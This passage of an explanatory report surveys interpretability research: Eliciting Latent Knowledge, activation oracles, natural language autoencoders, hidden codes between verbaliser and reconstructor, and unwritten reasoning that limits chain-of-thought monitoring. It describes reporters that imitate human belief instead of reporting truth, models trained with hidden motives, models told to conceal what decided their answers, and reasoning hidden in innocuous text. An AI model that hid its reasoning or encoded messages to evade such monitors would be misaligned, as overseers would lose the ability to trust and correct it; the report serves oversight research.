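Features that people can name also leave much of the network's accuracy unexplained. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* cites earlier work in which a combination of named measurements, such as colour, disc shape and the position of an artery, scored about 78 per cent in young adults, compared with 97 for the network on the same kind of measure. The comparison is rough because the groups of patients differed. According to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes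 mellitus, and smoking*, the features behind the networks' predictions remain elusive. They could be one pattern that nobody has a concept for, or hundreds of slight differences that would each be easy to name. In the second case, the obstacle to describing them would be length rather than vocabulary. There is not yet enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

### When nobody notices the mismatch

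In chess and in the eye clinic, researchers could check answers against the outcome of a game or a patient's records. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu consider what happens when no such check is available. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might fool the cameras, and the AI's internal model might register this even though the footage looks normal. The owners therefore train a second system, a reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

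"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond, and a "reporter" trained to answer people's questions about what the AI knows. The reporter is meant to translate the AI's knowledge into human terms, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the camera footage. Both methods give the same answers whenever people know the truth, so training on those cases doesn't distinguish between them. Mismatched concepts make this problem worse. If no single part of the AI's model represents the diamond, and the model tracks something much more fine-grained, translation becomes complicated and training may favour the simpler method of imitating human judgement. The reporter would answer questions about the diamond fluently with either method.

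This argument applies even to questions that can be answered in English. Christiano, Cotra and Xu are mainly concerned with cases where the diamond has plainly gone and a person who knew the facts would say so. One response is to look for concepts without using human labels, so that there is no human judgement to imitate. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* mentions the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should carry over to superhuman systems. But the chess study suggests that a concept found this way does not come with a name.

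Verbalisers raise a similar worry because they learn their English from people, who have written a great deal about deceit, ambition and the fear of death. A verbaliser may describe an unfamiliar state in these familiar terms. This error would be harder to catch than an invented detail such as the white jacket, because the description may still predict behaviour fairly well. Suppose a verbaliser describes an activation as "wants to avoid being shut down". If that is right, changing the activation should alter what the model does when someone threatens to switch it off. If the activation only marks text about machines being turned off, it should be just as strong when the model reads the shutdown instructions in a laptop manual. Researchers can test which explanation is right, but only if they think of the second one.

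### Davidson on languages nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the idea of wholly alien concepts makes no sense.

1. Two sets of concepts would differ completely only if no significant part of one language could go into the other.
2. The alien language would still have to be a language, and one that fits the facts, which amounts to saying that most of what its speakers hold is true.
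3. The best account of truth in a language, which Davidson took from the logician Alfred Tarski, pairs each sentence with a translation: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.
4. So nobody understands what it would be for sentences to be true and yet impossible to translate.

Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that this makes reality depend on what people can grasp. Humans who never developed beyond a mental age of nine could not understand much of what adults know, but they would be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to understand. Some other mind might likewise know things that no human could understand.

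For networks, the argument is weaker at the second step. Researchers can study an activation without treating it as a true sentence. Without translating anything, Schut and colleagues used arithmetic to pick out directions in AlphaZero and showed that training on the matching positions improved a player. Davidson could reply that they had found a cause but weren't justified in calling it a concept. Someone who wants to know what caused an output can accept that and still ask for a description of the cause.

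Davidson was more accommodating about partial failures of translation. If a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a "yawl", a similar two-masted boat, he may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may use the word differently from you. You can decide only by assuming that he agrees with you about most other things, and sometimes nothing will settle it. Davidson concluded that there is no sharp line between having different concepts and having different beliefs, not that people always mean the same thing.

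Hewitt and colleagues expect to find this sort of mismatch in networks, so Davidson's argument against total failure doesn't refute their position. His treatment of partial failure suggests a way to handle the mismatch. If a network's "sentiment" unit responds to sarcastic praise, one could say that the network has a different concept, or that it has the human concept but misapplies it to sarcasm. The explanation "it responds to praise, including sarcastic praise" is accurate either way. This approach works as long as the exceptions are few enough to list, and Davidson's argument gives no reason to expect that they will be.

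### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

There would be less need for new words if different networks learned the same concepts as one another and as people. There is some evidence that they do. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's activations, although the program had never seen a human game. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when one learned from images and another from text. However, the agreement they measured between image and text networks was still low, at most about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

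Other results suggest that human concepts match a network's simple concepts better than they match whatever makes the strongest play possible. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could read human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. They describe the deeper representations as alien. A more mundane possibility is that the network does not retain information it has already used to choose its move.

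Hewitt and colleagues doubt that scale will close the gap between human concepts and those of networks. Models improved for years by becoming more like people, but a system that surpasses people must do something people do not yet know how to do. Networks can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Gemma and Gemini both treat "lack" as a request for brevity, which no human speaker does, perhaps because one company trained them on similar data. Even transformers that learn to add modulo 113 don't all learn the same method. If networks do come to share concepts that people lack, a word coined for one of those concepts would at least be worth learning, because it would apply to more than one model.

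## How much of an internal state survives translation into English

Researchers have been describing networks' internal states in ordinary English since 2023, and they can now measure some of what the descriptions lose. That year, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a single neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019, and write one line describing what the passages had in common. They repeated this for many neurons and scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the OpenAI team warned that this score doesn't show whether a description captures what a neuron does or only something that accompanies it.

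*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the descriptions through two stricter tests. For a description such as "names of cities", the first test checks whether the neuron is active on every text that names a city and on no others. The second changes the neuron's activation, which should change what the model does with the city if the neuron carries the concept. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model used the concept. The paper leaves open how much of this failure comes from using English and how much from describing single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

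Researchers then moved from describing neurons to describing the directions found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, and each direction tends to have a more uniform meaning than a neuron. The labels for these directions still mostly come from the passages that activate them. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that some of these labels are too broad and some miss what the direction does to the output. They trained a model to write the label from the direction alone. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the new labels agreed with the existing ones for about half of a broad sample of directions at layer 16, but for only about a quarter at layer 53. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is right, because the existing labels came from example passages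 and may have the faults described above.

### Activation oracles

A verbaliser describes a single activation, the model's state at one token of one text, whereas a neuron's description is a general claim about any input. One kind of verbaliser, the activation oracle, answers questions about the activation. Anthropic's researchers make an oracle from a copy of the model under study. They add the model's activations to the oracle's own at placeholder tokens in a prompt, and train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as whether a text is positive or which words came just before the token.

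In one test, the model under study had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the researchers asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?" The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, even though they had trained only on activations from the original model, before it was taught a secret.

Anthropic's researchers worry that an oracle may report conclusions that the model never reached. For example, a model might represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that the user is Irish, and an oracle could combine these clues and draw the conclusion itself. The question put to the oracle can also prompt a guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings of the question moved their oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

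### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, consist of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes text about an activation without being given a question, and the reconstructor has to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

1. The model under study reads some text. The researchers copy its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length 1.
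2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation in place of one token's initial list of numbers. It writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the passages and produces its own list of numbers.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring the second list closer to the first.

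The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the rebuilt one *ĥ*:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor can learn from this error directly. The verbaliser's output is a choice of words, so it learns through reinforcement learning, which makes the descriptions that led to smaller errors more likely.

The loss does not require readable English. In early runs that began from plain copies, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text behind each activation. They later penalise the verbaliser for departing from the style of those summaries.

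They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. The pairs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Because the formula squares distances, these scores make the rebuilt activations seem closer to the originals than they are. At 0.7, the typical distance between the rebuilt activation and the original is √0.3, or 55 per cent, of the typical distance between an activation and the average.

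Still, 0.7 is high for descriptions of at most 150 tokens. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached it for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. If the 3,584 numbers in the model's activations varied independently and equally, the rate-distortion formula would limit descriptions of that length to about 0.63, so the variation in real activations must be concentrated in relatively few directions.

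### Looking for hidden codes

A high score would be misleading if the two models had developed a private code in which, say, "velvet" stood for legal documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by altering the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their passages or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Compressing them to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but compression also removes information.

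Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same for a released Qwen verbaliser. When another model reworded a description, the rebuilt activation typically shifted by only 2.1 per cent of its distance from an activation rebuilt for a different conversation. Shuffling the words shifted it by 15 per cent. About one rewording in twenty shifted it by more than 25 per cent, and nobody could tell which ones by reading them.

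Paraphrasing or translating a description would not reveal a code made of false statements. "The text mentions King Jungjong" still mentions the king in French, so if the reconstructor has learned to treat his name as a signal for something else, the signal survives. Dingeto (2026) found such codes in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, using small artificial setups where the content of every activation was known. They appeared in all five runs with standard training. A second reconstructor, which had never seen the first pair's descriptions, relied on the coded claims far less but still used the true ones. Swapping the reconstructor is therefore a better test for hidden codes than rewording the text.

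### False details

Ordinary verbalisers often make false claims, whether or not they act as a code. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. In general, its claims about a text's theme are true much more often than its claims about names and details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims that recurred from token to token were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking single claims.

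Zhang and Turner tested whether good reconstruction needs true descriptions. They trained one Qwen verbaliser in the usual way and started another's training with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. They also report the figures for Opus 4.6.

| Verbaliser | Fraction of variance explained | Claims about the text that a judge model accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, usual start | 0.70 | 7.6%, down from 21% before reinforcement learning |
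| Qwen, false start | 0.68 | 0.7%, up from 0.08% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% for themes, 28% for names, 24% for details |

Only the first two rows are closely comparable, because the judges and their instructions differed between the Qwen and Claude rows. In those two, almost entirely false text can support nearly the same reconstruction as the usual text. One likely reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct words. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and a verbaliser that started from only the summaries' last paragraph, which concerns the final token, reached 0.67.

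Dingeto's audit of a released Qwen verbaliser supports the same conclusion. Replacing a specific claim with a false alternative noticeably changed the reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time.

Developers can also reward truth directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones during a short final phase of training, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge can only check claims against the text the model was reading, so this method can't directly correct a false claim about the model's reasoning.

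### Telling a true description from a false one

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction rewards text for identifying an activation, as a number plate identifies a car without describing it, and that the text can do so while being wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï tested part of this idea by using the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then choosing the description whose activation was closest in direction to the real one.

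The first experiment compared the verbaliser's description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations. Across 40 conversations with eight alternatives each, the right description won all 320 comparisons. The second experiment compared the right description with copies in which one claim had been made false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The right description won only 60.2 per cent of these comparisons, where guessing would give 50.

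This second figure comes from 35 conversations and one trained verbaliser. Its standard error is 6.7 percentage points, so it is about 1.5 standard errors above chance, with a 95 per cent interval from 47 to 73 per cent. The data are consistent with the verbaliser's text being moderately helpful in telling true claims from false ones, or no help at all.

In the comparison, Denamganaï also had to assume that the verbaliser's own description was true, although most of the specific claims in Zhang and Turner's Qwen descriptions were false. Some rival descriptions may therefore have replaced one false claim with another. The original should not be expected to win in those cases, so the comparison could make the verbaliser look worse than it is. On the other hand, the choice of judge favours the verbaliser, because the reconstructor trained alongside it and could compare each candidate with the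 real activation, which a person reading the text can't do. Both experiments concern only claims about the conversation, so it is unknown whether descriptions of a model's plans or intentions do better.

### Whether the text says more than the prompt

A description of an internal state can be true but contain only information that was already in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines information as privileged if it is available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. The paper tests two earlier methods: Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a model without special training, and LIT, which trains a model to answer questions about activations.

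On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT answered 64 per cent correctly from the activations of a Llama model. An ordinary copy of Llama that saw only the prompt and the question also scored 64 per cent. When another model was trained to recover the prompt from the activations, answers based on the recovered prompt were about as good as LIT's on most kinds of question. So a verbaliser could succeed by working out what the prompt said and answering from its own knowledge.

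To separate what the model under study knew from what the verbaliser knew, Li and colleagues invented people and taught the model under study facts about them, such as their favourite foods. When both the people and the facts were entirely made up, verbalisers that hadn't learned the facts scored zero on all six kinds of question. When the researchers taught the facts only to the verbaliser, it still supplied them 12 to 50 per cent of the time, depending on the question and method. Guessing may explain some of these answers, but hardly all of them.

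Neither method is an autoencoder, and the models were small, but the same worry applies to autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full text would probably do well on all their basic tests. One of their cases is harder to explain from the text alone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before the only obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English while leaving the replies in the original language. Anyone reading the English prompt would have had little reason to suspect this.

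Li and colleagues propose two kinds of test for future verbalisers. One uses facts that only the model under study knows, because it had extra training or a later cut-off date for its training data. The other uses questions that the verbaliser and the model under study answer differently, to see whether the verbaliser changes its answer when it receives that model's activations. Both are good controls for the verbaliser's own knowledge. However, failing the first test would be ambiguous, because a model can know a fact that isn't present in the activation being read. Passing the second might show only that the verbaliser had read the coming answer from a late layer, and not the reason for it.

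Some existing results resemble the first kind of test. The activation oracles, for example, could not have learned the secret words from their own training. It is less clear whether an audit with natural language autoencoders qualifies. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive and had another model try to find it without access to the training data. The auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent without it. But the verbaliser had started as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so it may have drawn on information from that model's training instead of reading the motive from the activations. This matters little to an auditor trying to find the motive, but it makes the audit a less reliable measure of how much the text conveys about an activation.

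Bazzani and Mossing compared descriptions with the original text more directly. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book extract, or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the clues were there. Qwen had apparently picked up on them but couldn't report the answer when asked. Alternatively, the verbaliser may have drawn the inference itself, as in the case of the Irish user.

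### What the missing variance may contain

A description that recovers 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in an activation may miss little of what caused the output or most of it.

Denamganaï's measurements show that getting an important fact wrong can have little effect on the reconstruction. The rebuilt activations pointed about 22 degrees away from the originals. Making one claim in the description false increased this error by only 0.06 degrees on average, while substituting the description of another conversation increased it by about 24 degrees. Yet a single detail can make an answer wrong, as when someone asks about trademarks and gets advice about copyright. The reconstructor may be bad at using such details, so the real activations for the two subjects could be further apart than this small increase suggests. Either way, the score barely rewards the verbaliser for getting the detail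 right.

The missing part can also be unimportant, as it was in the explanation of the network that adds modulo 113. Similarly, a language model's activation may contain traces of earlier words that no later layer uses.

Descriptions that recover more variance are not always more useful. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen answer maths problems immediately, so that any working had to happen in its activations, and checked whether the descriptions named a plausible method. The descriptions did so more often early in training than later, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser may have replaced information about the method with information that accounted for more of the variance.

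The score also doesn't reflect some differences between descriptions, because the reconstructor has to make a single best guess. A description that fits two opposite activations leads to the same guess as one that fits only activations midway between them. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes rewarding text for how well it predicts the whole range of activations it fits, but acknowledges that this may still reward unsupported claims.

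Each of these figures concerns a single activation from one layer at one token, which is a small part of the model's state. Bazzani and Mossing trained their basic verbaliser on activations from layer 24, but it named some secret words more reliably when they gave it activations from earlier layers. A version that read 28 layers at once recovered more of those words.

### Changing the text and putting the activation back

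Interventions test for causes more directly. In the rabbit-to-mouse experiment, where about half of the attempts worked, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed "habit" to "house" in the description. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference, Δ, to the real one:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change. At strengths of 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" replaced it about equally often, but some lines broke down, and one ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

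Because the edited text contained "mouse", the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. The edit named no number, so the model could not have copied its answer from it.

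Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added numbers act like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that this part of the model's state affects its choice, but not whether "belief" is the right word. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

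Both experiments add the *difference* between two rebuilt activations, so any error common to the two cancels out. They can therefore succeed even if the description leaves out much of what the original activation does. A stricter test is to put the rebuilt activation in place of the original, run the rest of the model, and compare the probabilities it gives to the next token. For scale, one can do the same with the average activation:

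share of the effect kept = 1 − (change in output with the rebuilt activation) / (change in output with the average activation)

If a description recovered 70 per cent of the variance but kept 95 per cent of the effect, the missing variance would hardly matter for that output. If it kept only 20 per cent of the effect, most of the cause would be in the part the description missed. The comparison works only if substituting the average activation noticeably changes the output. Otherwise the output must depend on information from other tokens or layers, and almost any replacement would appear to work.

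Fraser-Taliente and colleagues directly replaced the original activation with one rebuilt from the edited rhyme description. This made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse" when they used an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. So in that model, a rebuilt activation could carry enough information to determine the rhyme. The failure with Opus is harder to interpret, because the plan may be at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the rebuilt activation may be too inaccurate. The test used an edited description and a single rhyme, so it doesn't measure how much of the effect an unedited description would keep on ordinary text.

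Another test of a description is whether it helps predict what would have happened if the input had been different, as the definition of a causal reason requires. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether its answer changed. A judge model then used a description of the activation at the mark to infer whether the mark had influenced the answer. The descriptions became more useful for this during the first 100 rounds of training, but neither further training nor any of the researchers' improvements to the method increased their usefulness.

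Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues on predicting whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, predicted this no better than reading the transcript alone. An activation may record how a model interpreted the prompt it received and contain little about how it would have interpreted another. In that case, a researcher has to remove the mark and run the model again to find out whether the mark caused the answer.

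## How much reasoning transformers do without writing it down

A description of one activation covers one moment of a computation. A model can compute many intermediate results between reading a question and writing an answer, and none of them has to appear as text. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from Dallas to Texas to Austin and wrote only "Austin". To estimate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, researchers count the steps its design allows between one written token and the next. They also test models on problems while letting them write only the answer.

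### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Suppose each of a thousand people has instructions to hand any parcel they receive to one particular person in the group, and someone asks a model who will hold a certain parcel after 256 passes. Following the parcel from hand to hand takes 256 steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. Anyone who can do many calculations at once can find the answer faster. The first round works out, for all thousand people, where a parcel starting with them would be after two passes. The second round uses that list to find the positions after four passes, and each later round doubles the number of passes again, reaching 256 in the eighth.

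A transformer does this kind of parallel work on a vast scale within one forward pass, so whether it has to write anything down depends on the longest chain of steps that no shortcut can remove, not on the amount of arithmetic in the problem. Some problems probably have very long chains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions with partly random results. If certain widely believed conjectures are true, no feasible amount of parallel work can solve that problem in a small number of rounds.

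A transformer can carry a result from its last layers back to its first only by writing it down, so a model that needs more steps than its layers allow has to write something. This is the main reason to expect long reasoning to show up in the text, but it doesn't apply to reasoning that fits within the layers.

### Counting steps with circuits

To turn this into a number, Brown-Cohen and colleagues borrow a measure called circuit depth from the theory of computation. They break a network's arithmetic into gates. A gate adds or multiplies two numbers, picks the larger or smaller of them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Many circuits can compute the same function *f*, so the definition takes the shallowest:

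depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C that compute f, of the longest path through C

The number of gates in the circuits must also grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of weights. Without this limit, a huge table listing the right output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

The next step is to mark the points people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens in the prompt and those the model writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between readable points.

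Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero.

| Stage | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
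| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first layer has nothing to add because there is only one input. In the later stages, adding four numbers takes two rounds because a gate can add only two numbers at a time. The first round adds two pairs, and the second adds their sums. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. The four units in a layer work at the same time, so they count once. The network performs 47 operations, but its longest chain of dependent operations has a length of 9.

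### What the figures for Gemma 3 mean

The same method gives these results for Google's Gemma 3 models. *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

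The logarithm comes from attention, which adds up numbers from every earlier token. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's bound.

These are upper bounds because nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a network this large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one circuit that performs the network's computation, but a shallower one may exist.

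Even the exact depth would measure how many steps in a row the design allows, not how many the model uses. Gemma uses the same layers to continue "Paris is the capital of" as to attempt a hard sum, so the bound is the same for both. Most of the steps are also routine arithmetic. For example, adding up 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, which hardly count as reasoning. The figure of 11,662 is therefore useful mainly for comparing designs.

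### Recurrent and latent designs

Some designs let results reach later computation without passing through text. A recurrent network carries a running state from each token to the next, so a chain of steps can run along the whole text. With *L* layers, *T* tokens and activations of *D* numbers, and leaving out constant factors, the depths grow as follows:

ordinary transformer: L × (log T + log D)

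recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

For 60 layers, 100,000 tokens and activations of 4,096 numbers, the first formula gives about 1,700 and the second about 1.2 million. If a model feeds its final activation back in as its next input, a chain can go through all the layers again at every step, so the depth is roughly that of one pass multiplied by the number of steps. If the model can also store unreadable notes and consult them in later conversations, the depth has no limit.

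A looped transformer, a milder case, runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell from a model's chain of thought which factor had decided its answer, after the model was told to conceal that factor. When Ouro, a small looped model, went from four loops to eight, the monitor's success fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic problems and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science problems. Trends in other subjects were weaker or different. But looped models were not substantially harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth, so extra loops seem to affect monitoring as extra layers would.

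### A measure that developers can calculate before training

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. In work that first appeared in September 2026, Sheffield and colleagues propose a definition strict enough for developers to use in reporting, and call the resulting measure NLS depth. Text counts as a readable bottleneck if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, if nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, and if training never adjusts the tokens as though they were continuous numbers.

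The definition of NLS depth deliberately ignores most of what happens to a model after its initial training, so a chain of thought that has drifted into gibberish under reinforcement learning still counts as readable. This lets a developer work out NLS depth from the design and the training plan alone, before deciding whether to build the model. Sheffield and colleagues call it an imperfect proxy and want developers to track the measure alongside direct tests of how well people can monitor a model.

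The definition also excludes some fluent English, such as text from a natural language autoencoder that developers have strongly optimised to encode activations, because its words may have become a code for numbers. The measure classifies text by where it came from, on the theory that tokens learned from human writing tend to keep their human meanings.

In open models, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. The most disputed recent case is a closed model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text, and press reports have described it as a looped transformer. According to Sheffield and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.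 If so, most of what Astra can do without writing probably comes from better use of its depth, which counting steps would not measure.

### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

Experiments measure how much reasoning models do within the depth they have. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made Claude Opus 4.5 and other models answer competition maths problems immediately. He began the Claude models' replies with "Answer:" so that the next thing they wrote had to be the number.

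On better-known collections of problems, Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90 per cent right without writing any steps. Its success didn't depend on how hard the problems were, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. On a new set of 907 problems assembled to avoid this, mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school ones, it got 45 per cent right without writing any steps and 91 per cent when it could write out its reasoning.

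When the prompt stated each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a good student three to four minutes. For example, it correctly counted the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs, which is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105. It gave a wrong answer when asked how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. The correct answer is 8.

The solving times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, not measurements of students. Greenblatt asked it how long each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. The model's success rate fell smoothly as these estimates rose, which is encouraging, but the same would happen if the estimates partly reflected what the model itself found hard.

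Results of this kind give a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Researchers fit a curve to the model's chance of success *p* on tasks that take people a time *t*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β sets how steeply the probability of success *p* falls as the task length *t* increases, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which *p* is one half.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, 2026) was a larger study with better evidence of how long tasks take people. It tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks that included maths, coding, factual knowledge and tool use. Some sets came with real human times, and the researchers ran small trials with people for others. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times. As a check, the researchers also measured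 difficulty by the fewest tokens of written reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to reach a correct answer across eight attempts.

| Measure of difficulty | GPT-5.5 without written steps | Time to double | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time | About 3 minutes | 373 days | 167 to 691 days |
| Tokens written by o3-mini | About 1,500 | 437 days | 341 to 571 days |

The interval for human time is wide, from about 1.4-fold to 4.5-fold growth a year. The token measure has a narrower interval and doesn't rely on a model's guesses about human time, so it is better evidence for steady growth. If the central trends continue, Ward and colleagues expect horizons of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Horizons with written reasoning have grown faster, doubling every 182 days in an earlier study of software tasks. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most of the gains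 began to come from written reasoning.

The three-minute horizon is a lower bound. Models rarely practise answering without writing out steps, so better prompts might reveal more unwritten reasoning. A model could also learn to hide its reasoning inside text that looks innocuous. The horizon measures how much models can reason without writing it down, but some write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

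Later evidence suggests that models gain this ability as they improve in general. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to architecture also help. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence linking text prediction to unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties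 that make models easy to oversee are weakening faster than they had expected.

### Meaningless text that improves the answer

Greenblatt also put text with no bearing on the problem between the question and the answer. Opus 4.5 still wrote nothing but a number.

| Text before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Counting from 1 to 300 | 51% |
| A long row of dots | 50% |
| 300 words of dummy Latin | 51% |
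| The problem, stated five times in all | 51% |

A gain as large as the one from counting would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million such experiments. Greenblatt estimates that the best filler or repetition makes a model's time horizon about 1.3 times as long.

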